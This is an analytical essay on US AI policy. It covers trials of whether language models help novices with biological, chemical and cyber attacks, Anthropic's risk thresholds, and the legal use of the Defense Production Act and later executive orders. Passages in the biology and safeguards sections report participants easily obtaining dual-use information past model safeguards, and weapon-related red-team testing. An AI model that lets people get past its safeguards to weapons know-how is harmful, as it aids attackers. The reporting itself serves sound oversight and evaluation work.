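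There were some signs that language models helped. On the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without (P = 0.059), and people with models got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. A statistical model fitted after the trial to the pooled tasks estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

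*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, calls the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That fits both studies. Someone who judges the danger from test questions alone will therefore probably overestimate it, at least for novices.

### Why a null result does not settle the matter

Hong and colleagues' trial was large for its kind, but they had planned for far more than the nine successes they observed. Before the trial began, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report the forecast success rates as 12 percent without AI models and 27 percent with them. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36 percent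 chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its result is compatible with models making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

No practical trial could detect a change in the likelihood of rarer events. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a trial would need more than 23,000 people in each group, by the standard sample-size formula, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

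Hong and colleagues warn that their estimate may not apply to the worst case or to models with better tools and interfaces. The models they tested were more than a year old by late 2026. Their participants were novices with four hours' training in using a chatbot. A trained biologist moving into an unfamiliar speciality might gain more, because she knows which questions to ask and can recognise a wrong answer.

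Sceptics can reasonably reply that the laboratory work was difficult largely because it took manual skill and judgement, and a model that knows more biology may not supply either. The large effect that some people predicted did not appear when it was tested. If they can dismiss every null result because a newer model has since come out, no trial will ever count against their prediction. The order was also partly a forecast, since it set a training threshold above existing systems, and a forecast needs a date by which it can be judged wrong.

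GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* proposes running laboratory trials about every six months, which would partly answer this question. It also says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real effects, and that companies should prepare safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

### Newer trials and a moving baseline

The trial by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, from July 2026, is the largest of these. It tested a pre-release model from Amazon, where several of the researchers worked. The 527 non-expert participants wrote attack plans in one of four fields (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) using either internet search or the model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones had been written with the model. The team decided in advance that the model's help would count as material only if the improvement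 was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, both for people planning from scratch and for people revising an earlier plan.

Only the radiological field met that test, and biology showed the least effect. The chemical results illustrate marginal risk well. Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69 percent of cases, but the model gave no material advantage over a search engine. A developer who looked only at the quality of the answers would have reached a much more alarming conclusion.

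Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) instead compares the AI company's Beam model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available, to estimate how much risk Beam would add. Ten novices used each model to write a plan. Eight of the Kimi users and nine of the Beam users scored zero, and Reflection says the result is not statistically significant.

The choice of baseline matters. A company deciding whether to release a new model can reasonably compare it with the models people already have. But if each model is only slightly more helpful than the last, every release can pass that test while the total help available keeps growing. A government interested in the effect of AI as a whole would want a comparison with the internet alone. That comparison is getting harder to make as search engines add AI answers, which Hong and colleagues had to block for their control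 group.

| Trial | Models | Compared with | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Summer 2023 | Internet | Written plans, 15 teams | No significant difference |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Internet | Written tasks, 100 people | Small gains, not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly mid-2025 | Internet | Computer tasks, 57 people | 4.16 times more accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | Internet | Laboratory work, 153 people | No significant difference |
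| Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues | Amazon, pre-release | Internet | Written plans, 527 people | Material help in one field of four |
| Reflection | Beam, pre-launch | Kimi K3 | Written plans, 20 people | Both medians zero |

### Anthropic's assessments in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. It describes a model at the lower threshold, CB-1, as able to "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". A model at the higher threshold, CB-2, could replace the rare experts a team needs to develop a new weapon.

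In June, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 at CB-1 but called the CB-2 decision "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also places that model at CB-1, not CB-2, because the model's weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce experts.

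The description of CB-1 is close to the order's phrase about lowering the barrier for non-experts. Anthropic therefore treats its current models as having roughly the capability that the order's drafters feared. The largest laboratory trial did not find that capability in mid-2025 models. Both conclusions could be right, since the models have improved. But Anthropic's judgement draws on many kinds of test, and outsiders can't check it as easily as a trial with a control group.

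In November, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 by having teams use it on difficult scientific projects, one of which involved viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model apparently saved the teams a great deal of time, but their plans would probably not have worked.

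Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but he wants to know what score would have changed that conclusion, and he doubts that the method would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic also reworded the threshold, which had concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. The company calls this a clarification. Under the older wording, it would have been harder to classify a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers as below the threshold.

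### From biology to software

The claim about skill is easier to test in software. Attacking a computer requires no laboratory or manual skill, and a model that can run programs may carry out much of the work itself. Testers can give it a practice target and see whether it breaks in, which is much more direct than asking specialists to guess whether a written plan would succeed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. In June the company wrote that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8, but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview, on tests of skills such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that, without safeguards, people could misuse such abilities "to cause serious damage". The company worked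 with the US government to offer the less restricted version to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

Executive Order 14409, signed eight weeks after the Mythos Preview card, defined its covered models by a classified test of cyber capability. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the new evidence influenced this choice. The July 2026 policy on high-risk research still provided for monitoring AI in biology.

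The cyber evidence is stronger on what models can do than on how much risk they add. Skilled attackers already had tools and knowledge, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. Anthropic says defenders have used them to secure critically important software. In September it reported that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the system card, but Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of attack. In tests without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, and it refused malicious requests least often.

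### Acting through developers

Developers can act on these dangers. After its trial, Amazon trained its model further and updated its filters for radiological questions, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in repeat tests. CBS News reports in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. If the description is accurate, these users had scientific training, unlike the novices in most of the trials.

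The protections have gaps. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for 11 months of contractor exchanges and that the company downgraded its earlier verdict as a result. This shows how much depends on a company noticing its own mistakes, though it doesn't mean that anyone misused those exchanges.

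Safeguards also block legitimate work. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85 percent, because it had been blocking too many harmless ones. Anthropic kept its restrictions on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. By November, biomedical researchers could apply for the less restricted version of the same model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

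The companies chose most of these measures themselves. The measures are evidence that a government could get results by working through developers, and that some developers will act without being told. The 2023 order's reporting requirement would have helped officials find gaps like the one in Anthropic's filters, but not gaps at the developer of Kimi K3, the Chinese model that Reflection used as its baseline.

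## Why did the order rely on the Defense Production Act?

In 2023 no federal law required AI companies to show the government their safety tests. The commitments that AI companies made that July were voluntary, and export controls and biosecurity policy were poorly suited to AI. A new statute would have had to pass a divided Congress. The Defense Production Act (DPA) was already in force, and one of its sections lets the President demand information from a company whether or not it exports anything or takes public money.

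The idea of applying the Act to AI predated the order. In 2021, James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, wrote about it for the Georgetown research centre that Jason Matheny founded and where Ben Buchanan had worked. The idea could plausibly have reached the White House through the centre, although no drafter seems to have confirmed this.

### The three live titles

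Congress passed the Act in September 1950 to organise American industry for the Korean War. Levin (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, counts seven original titles. Four of them, which covered requisitioning, prices and wages, labour disputes and credit, lapsed in 1953. The other three remain:

- Title I lets the President put government orders ahead of a company's other work, make companies accept such orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities. In April 2020 the health department used it for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators.
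- Title III lets him expand supply with loans, purchases and subsidies. The Defense Department reported 56 active projects under it in 2024.
- Title VII holds the definitions, the expiry date and several separate powers, including the power to collect information.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, also runs the main system of priority orders under Title I of the Defense Production Act and surveys industry under Title VII. When the 2023 order told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from AI companies, the work went to BIS, whose officials already used the Act and the term "dual-use".

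### What section 705 lets the President demand

Section 705 of the Act, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, gives the President the power to collect information. He can require reports from "any person", including corporations, make them keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony. He can act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to obtain what is necessary or appropriate, "in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

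Anyone who wilfully refuses to provide the information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing, so the prison term is the stronger deterrent. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish its information unless the President decides that secrecy would harm the national defense.

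The President must have regulations that allow an inquiry only after a competent official has defined its scope and purpose, and only if no federal agency already has adequate data.

Commerce had mostly used the power to survey particular industries that supply the armed forces, asking what companies could make and what stopped them from making more. It still runs such surveys. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Pentagon would ask about 500 manufacturers what was holding back 3D printing in the defence industry.

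### Reports on training, security and tests

Section 4.2(a) of the order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or had shown an intention to do so. The companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected the training process from attack. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how they kept the weights secure, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of each cluster.

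NIST was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to describe any tests they had run of a model's ability to help people outside governments with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy or spread itself. The order did not require companies to run any tests.

The reporting duty began at the end of January 2024. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies had agreed on categories of tests but had no common standard to meet. Buchanan told him that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", and that companies had to meet that bar. An official might explain a rule on car brakes the same way, but the order set no bar, and section 705 gives officials no power to hold back a model with bad test results.

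BIS piloted a survey of companies that year, then proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. The rule would have required American companies to notify BIS every quarter if they had trained a model above the order's general compute threshold, had acquired a computing cluster above a similar limit, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. The questions would have covered the subjects listed in the order, plus any other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. BIS expected the rule to apply to no more than about 15 companies.

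It accepted comments until October 11 and had not issued a final rule when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The proposal seems to have gone no further. Since the rescission did not change section 705, a later President could make the same demands.

### Did "dual-use" do any legal work?

The Act's powers depend on its definition of "national defense", which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, treats as setting the scope and limits of the President's authority. The definition in the U.S. Code covers "programs for military and energy production or construction", aid to foreign militaries, stockpiling, space, homeland security and any directly related activity. It also includes emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration".

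In 1950 the Act's definition of "national defense" covered only the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission, other agencies concerned with defence, and military aid to allies. Congress added space in 1970, emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. Under the 1950 wording, the government would have found it much harder to justify demanding a chatbot's test results. By 2023 it could cite terrorism and attacks on power grids as well as war.

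The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model fits this part of the Defense Production Act (DPA) well. The DPA defines critical infrastructure in nearly the same words as the PATRIOT Act, which is probably the source of the harm clause in section 3(k) of the order. A model that met the order's definition therefore also endangered things the DPA exists to protect. This connection depends on the harm clause, so it would have held equally well if the order had called the models "frontier" or "covered" instead of "dual-use".

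After a 1992 rewrite, the DPA's definition of "critical technology" included any "emerging or dual use technology" that the President designated. At the time, the Pentagon used the term approvingly for technology it could share with civilian buyers. In 2009 Congress replaced the phrase with any technology the President designates as "essential to the national defense". A President could have used the earlier wording to bring AI under the Act's provisions on critical technologies, but Section 705 did not require such a designation because it applies to any person.

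The order also directed Commerce to make American cloud companies report foreigners who rented computing power to train large models, and by January 2024, Boak reported, the department had drafted a rule. These provisions relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, under which export controls had continued after 2001, and on an existing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. They referred to large AI models that could be used in "malicious cyber-enabled activity", a phrase from the emergency declaration, rather than to dual-use foundation models, though the general threshold was again 10^26 operations. The same model could therefore have one name under the DPA and another under the emergency statute. The name in the cloud provisions repeated the words that gave the President his authority, but "dual-use" had no such connection to the DPA.

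The older, civil-military sense of "dual-use" supported the legal argument. When BIS explained its proposed rule, it had to show that AI developers belonged to the industrial base that supports national defense. It pointed out that makers of military equipment use AI models to improve accuracy and maneuverability, and that makers of signals intelligence devices use them to filter out noise. The order's own definition did not mention military use, but BIS discussed it because the statute required a link to defense.

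The military uses behind the older sense of "dual-use" were evidence that the Defense Production Act applied, but the label itself did not trigger the Act and was mostly presentation. It may have made relying on a defence statute seem more natural to a reader, or even to a judge, since courts tend to defer to presidents on national security. A judge would still have had to consider the definition and the facts.

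### Was the reporting duty lawful?

No company seems to have challenged the duty in court, so the arguments about it remain untested. Objections came mainly from Republicans. In March 2024, a House Oversight subcommittee led by Representative Nancy Mace held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI", where its Republican members objected to this use of a law meant for war and emergencies. Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticises the law more broadly. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), he describes it as a general tool of economic intervention that presidents of both parties have used under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense", chiefly to subsidise industries they favour.

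The legal objection is that the order turned a power to survey industry into a power to regulate it. Officials survey an industry to find out whether the country can make enough of something, and results showing that a model might help a terrorist make a pathogen have little to do with supply. Requiring companies to report every quarter, indefinitely, also looks more like supervision than a study. And the information must serve "the administration" of the DPA, so officials would have to explain which decision under the Act it would inform.

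Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, defended the 2024 proposal as a continuation of the bureau's long history of surveying defence industries. The text of section 705 supports him, because it mentions reports and continuing records and leaves a good deal to the President's discretion. The order also described its purpose as one of supply, ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". On this view, officials can't judge whether the armed forces or the power grid can depend on a model unless they know whether it is secure and how it fails. This argument is reasonable for reports on security and reliability, but weaker for reports on biological weapons, where the government was worried about the model's other users. Those reports would have to be justified on grounds of homeland security, which the definition of national defense also includes.

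Opponents could also have used the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before the executive claims a power of vast economic or political significance. The Court had relied on the doctrine in 2022 to limit the regulation of power plants. The argument would have been difficult to win against a reporting duty that covered a handful of companies and did not forbid them to do anything. The opponents' best reply would have been that the government was claiming oversight of a new industry that Congress had debated but not yet regulated.

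A third objection, that the order compelled speech, gained some strength while the order was in force. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held in *NetChoice v. Bonta* that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making online businesses write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court reached this conclusion even though companies would give the reports to state officials, not the public. An AI company could have argued that describing its model's dangers was similar. But most of what the order required was factual, such as where the weights were and what a test had found, and governments routinely require businesses to report facts. The requirement most open to this objection was probably the description of what a company had done to meet "safety objectives", because that calls for an opinion about what safety requires.

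On balance, the reporting duty had a better legal basis than its critics acknowledged, mostly because it required companies only to provide information. The legal question would have been much less clear if officials had used the reports to pressure a company into withholding a model, as Buchanan's remark about a bar suggested they might want to do.

### Hegseth's threat to Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the DPA if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract prohibited the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to these limits, but in January Hegseth ordered it to change all its AI contracts within 180 days to allow "any lawful use."

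In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which he calls an "enormous escalation" from the information-gathering power that Biden had used. How far Title I goes depends on what the government demands.

The Act's best-established power lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders for the product Anthropic already sells. That would not have helped Hegseth, who objected to the product's terms rather than the wait.

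Title I also lets the President require a company to accept a contract, and allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. These powers are written broadly, but Baker has documented that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Nobody knows whether these powers allow the government to demand a product that a company does not sell. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security think they do. Baker thinks Congress would have needed to say so clearly in the law. The Commerce Department's regulation also lets a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise.

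If the Pentagon wanted the same Claude model without the contract's restrictions, the two sides would disagree about whether that was a new product. The government could argue that it was not, because the weights and abilities were identical and only the contract terms differed. Anthropic could argue that it was, because the restrictions were part of what it sold and it offered nobody an unrestricted Claude. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, told Rozenshtein's readers not to expect "a slam dunk" for either side. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government.

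A demand that Anthropic retrain the model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Rozenshtein compares it with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge refused one of those requests, reasoning that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI was relying on a weaker statute, so the Pentagon would start from a better legal position. But forced retraining would also raise the First Amendment question of whether a company expresses its own values when it decides how a model should behave, which courts have not settled.

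Major questions arguments are stronger here than they were against the 2023 reports. As Rozenshtein notes, the Supreme Court had just used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. But a threat can work even if the government is unlikely to win in court, because refusing an order under the Act is a crime. A company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for emergency relief.

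The 2023 order had some influence on this dispute, though its "dual-use" label did not. Rozenshtein observes that Biden's use of the Act made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. He also points out that Republicans had called Biden's reporting duty overreach, and that a Republican administration was now threatening something far more coercive. Hegseth wanted a civilian product for military purposes, which is a clear case of dual use in the civil-military sense, but he did not need to call Claude dual-use because the legal question was still what was necessary for national defense.

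Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, Democrats on the committee that oversees the DPA, objected the next day. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Warren said that Congress had meant the Act to mobilise the economy in the interest of security, and that Trump and Hegseth should not use it to "extort American companies". The senators warned that using it as a weapon against companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus in support of a strong DPA". Hegseth ultimately declared Anthropic a supply chain risk instead of invoking the Act against it. Rozenshtein had called that step difficult to square with the claim that the company's technology was essential to defence.

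### Trump's claim of existing power

The Act came up again that September, after two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could lead to human extinction and Amodei proposed a plan for pacing its development. Trump answered on September 14 that no new controls were necessary, writing, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" (Reuters, *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, KSL). He did not name a statute in that post. Four days later, Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, for Fox News, that Trump was relying on the DPA and existing national security laws, and that experts said nobody had tested such tools on frontier models.

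The DPA probably does not give the President the power he described. Section 705 would let him find out what a company was training, but not stop it. Title I mainly lets him obtain things. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) adds that the President must find that the material in question is scarce and essential to the national defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A company about to release a dangerous model does not create that kind of shortage. He might try to allocate computing capacity away from such a company, and could cite the Act's words "upon such conditions" in support, but no President has used the Act that way. A Lawfare article on whether a President could require vetting of AI models also calls the DPA an "unlikely" basis for doing so.

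The Defense Production Act is useful to a government that wants to restrain a technology mainly as a way to gather information about it. The 2023 order used the section of the Act best suited to gathering that information.

### An Act that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress has extended it at least 53 times since 1950. It lapsed on October 1, 2025, when the government shut down. The funding law that Trump signed on November 12 restored it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). When Hegseth made his threat in February 2026, it was due to expire on September 30, 2026.

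Members of the House introduced a longer extension, H.R. 7688, on February 25, the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. They must have drafted most of it earlier, so it was not a response to the meeting. The bill, *To modernize and reauthorize the Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would keep the Act in force until September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on April 15, so the consensus that Warren and Kim were worried about had survived at least in that committee.

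The bill would let a President use Title I's priority powers only during a formally declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That would have added a step to Hegseth's plan, though perhaps not much of an obstacle, since a President can declare a national emergency himself. The bill would also raise the maximum fine under the information power from $10,000 to $100,000, forbid the President to use the information collected to obtain sensitive personal data, and set up a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, nobody had introduced a matching Senate bill by mid-August. Text that the House Rules Committee (2026) received in June, apparently for the annual defence bill, had similar conditions and a one-year limit on controlling the civilian distribution of any material.

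Congress meanwhile passed another short extension, with a clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moving the Act's expiration from September 30 to December 11, 2026. According to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the funding bill passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and became law on September 2. In early December 2026, the Act was therefore due to expire within days unless Congress extended it again.

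Section 705 might outlast the rest of the Act. It lets the President obtain information while the Act is in effect and for "two years thereafter", although an editorial note in the U.S. Code lists it among the sections that expire with the Act. If the Act lapses and the section's wording prevails, the President would lose the powers that Hegseth threatened to use but keep Section 705, which Biden relied on, until late 2028.

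## Did the term win over both parties and outlast the order?

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025. Sixteen months later he signed his own order on dangerous AI models, which never uses the term "dual-use". By then many politicians in both parties accepted that advanced AI could help people make weapons or break into computers. They still disagreed about what the government should do, and few had adopted Biden's term for the models.

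### Senators who shared the worry

In September 2023, seven weeks before the order, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for an AI law. They led the subcommittee that had heard testimony from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei that year. They called for an independent body to license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models and for export controls to keep advanced models from China and Russia. They also proposed letting people sue AI companies for harm and giving consumers and children more protection.

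In April 2024 the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King also proposed a framework for "extreme" AI risks. It dealt only with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers, and covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or meant for fields such as bioengineering. Developers would have had to notify an oversight body before training such a model and get a licence before releasing it. The licence could have allowed open release if the risk was low.

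That December the four senators and a Democrat, Maggie Hassan, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have put a safety review office in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended about two weeks later, and Romney retired.

These proposals are good evidence that some Republicans took the dangers seriously and that a few would accept a stronger remedy than Biden's. They are weak evidence of support for the term, because Hawley and Blumenthal wrote before the order existed and Romney's group called the models "frontier". The handful of senators involved also did not speak for their parties. In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a milder bipartisan bill to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in statute, but Congress never passed it.

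Hawley kept pursuing AI legislation after the order was rescinded. In September 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Energy Department would test the most advanced systems. A company that released one without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

Polls suggest that concern about AI also crosses party lines among voters. In a Gallup survey published in 2025, 80 percent of American adults, including large majorities in both parties, wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. The Pew Research Center found the same year that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Neither result shows whether people feared weapons more than fraud or lost jobs, and no prominent poll seems to have tested the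 term "dual-use".

### The rescission

In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, which they accused of hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas on AI. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in an order that revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, most of them unrelated to AI.

Trump later explained the revocation in terms of regulation. In the White House's December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he said he had revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". He did not deny in these explanations that a model could help someone make a pathogen.

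Trump cancelled the whole order, though he might have kept its security provisions if calling the models "dual-use" had won lasting Republican support. This is fairly strong evidence that the label did not protect the order, but weaker evidence of what Republicans thought of the security provisions themselves. The order also dealt with civil rights, labour and immigration, and it was one of 78 documents Trump repealed together, so he may not have weighed each part.

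### What the new administration kept

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", attacking the justification that the 2023 order had relied on. But he kept a good part of the institute's work, telling the centre to test commercial models for national security risks such as those from cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

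The next month, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It told CAISI to work with developers to test "frontier" models for these risks.

The plan proposed requiring institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The 2023 order had set up a similar condition on federal funding. This is the clearest case of one administration keeping the other's remedy as well as sharing its concern. The requirement may have been easier to keep because it burdened DNA suppliers and grant recipients, not AI companies.

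*Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), a trade order that Trump signed the same day, also refers to "general-purpose and frontier AI capabilities". The order aimed to get other countries to adopt American AI, so officials were using "frontier" as praise as well as in warnings. "Dual-use" had similarly been used both ways in the 1990s, when export officials treated it as a reason for control and the Pentagon treated it as a reason to buy.

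### A classified test of cyber ability

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It creates a category called the "covered frontier model" and gives most of the responsibility for it to security agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, has the central role. Section 3 works roughly as follows:

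1. The agencies develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on reaches the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that they can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

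Earlier drafts reportedly had a 90-day window, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. The final text says nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or "preclearance" of new models.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Computation used in training | Score on a test of cyber ability |
| Authority | Defense Production Act | No specific statute; voluntary |
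| Lead agency | Commerce Department | NSA decides; Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security share the work |
| What the government gets | Written reports, including test results | Access to the model itself |
| What is public | The definition and the thresholds | Neither the threshold nor the framework |

Unlike a compute threshold, the new trigger measures the feared ability more or less directly. But any company could check itself against the 2023 threshold, and anyone could dispute the number. Under the new order, only officials and the people they choose to tell know what level of ability activates the trigger. As WSGR Data Advisor points out, a developer has little means of challenging a decision based on a classified record and an undefined standard.

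The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. This would take time, but the centres already have the necessary security clearances and receive no money from the developers, so secrecy alone is not a good reason to refuse.

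The order's test also covers less than section 3(k) did. A model that made it much easier to produce a pathogen but was poor at hacking would presumably fall outside it. CAISI and the separate policy on high-risk research continued to cover biology.

In the Congressional Research Service's view, the order treats advanced models as "potential dual-use tools", much like the sensors, lasers and avionics on the Wassenaar lists. The comparison fits the concept of dual use, because the order is meant to have hospitals, banks and utilities defend themselves with the same models whose cyber abilities worry the government. It fits less well with how the controls operate, because Wassenaar members publish their lists and exporters must obey them, while the order's threshold is secret and participation is voluntary.

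The Congressional Research Service also sees a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security. That is a fair description of the two orders as a whole, but the 2023 order's main duty on developers was already about security. Trump's order gives intelligence and defence agencies a more prominent role without using "dual-use", so the term can't have been necessary to justify the policy on national-security grounds. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says that Anthropic's development of Mythos prompted the order. If so, the administration was persuaded by a demonstration of hacking ability after the label had failed to persuade it.

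### How voluntary is it?

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework is not classified, but the tests and thresholds are. Later that month, an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) and in mid-October, when the legal site Lawfare published Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

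Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing. His case, which the center published in August as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, depends largely on the order of events that summer. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, which forced the company to withdraw them. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch and was limiting it "at the request of the US government". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release.

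Strictly, a licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, and no known rule prohibited OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6. The company agreed to a request, but it did so just after a competitor had lost two products to government action, which makes the agreement look less voluntary. As far as is known, the 2023 order never delayed a release, whereas Trump's voluntary system held back a leading model for twelve days within a month of the system's creation, before the framework was finished.

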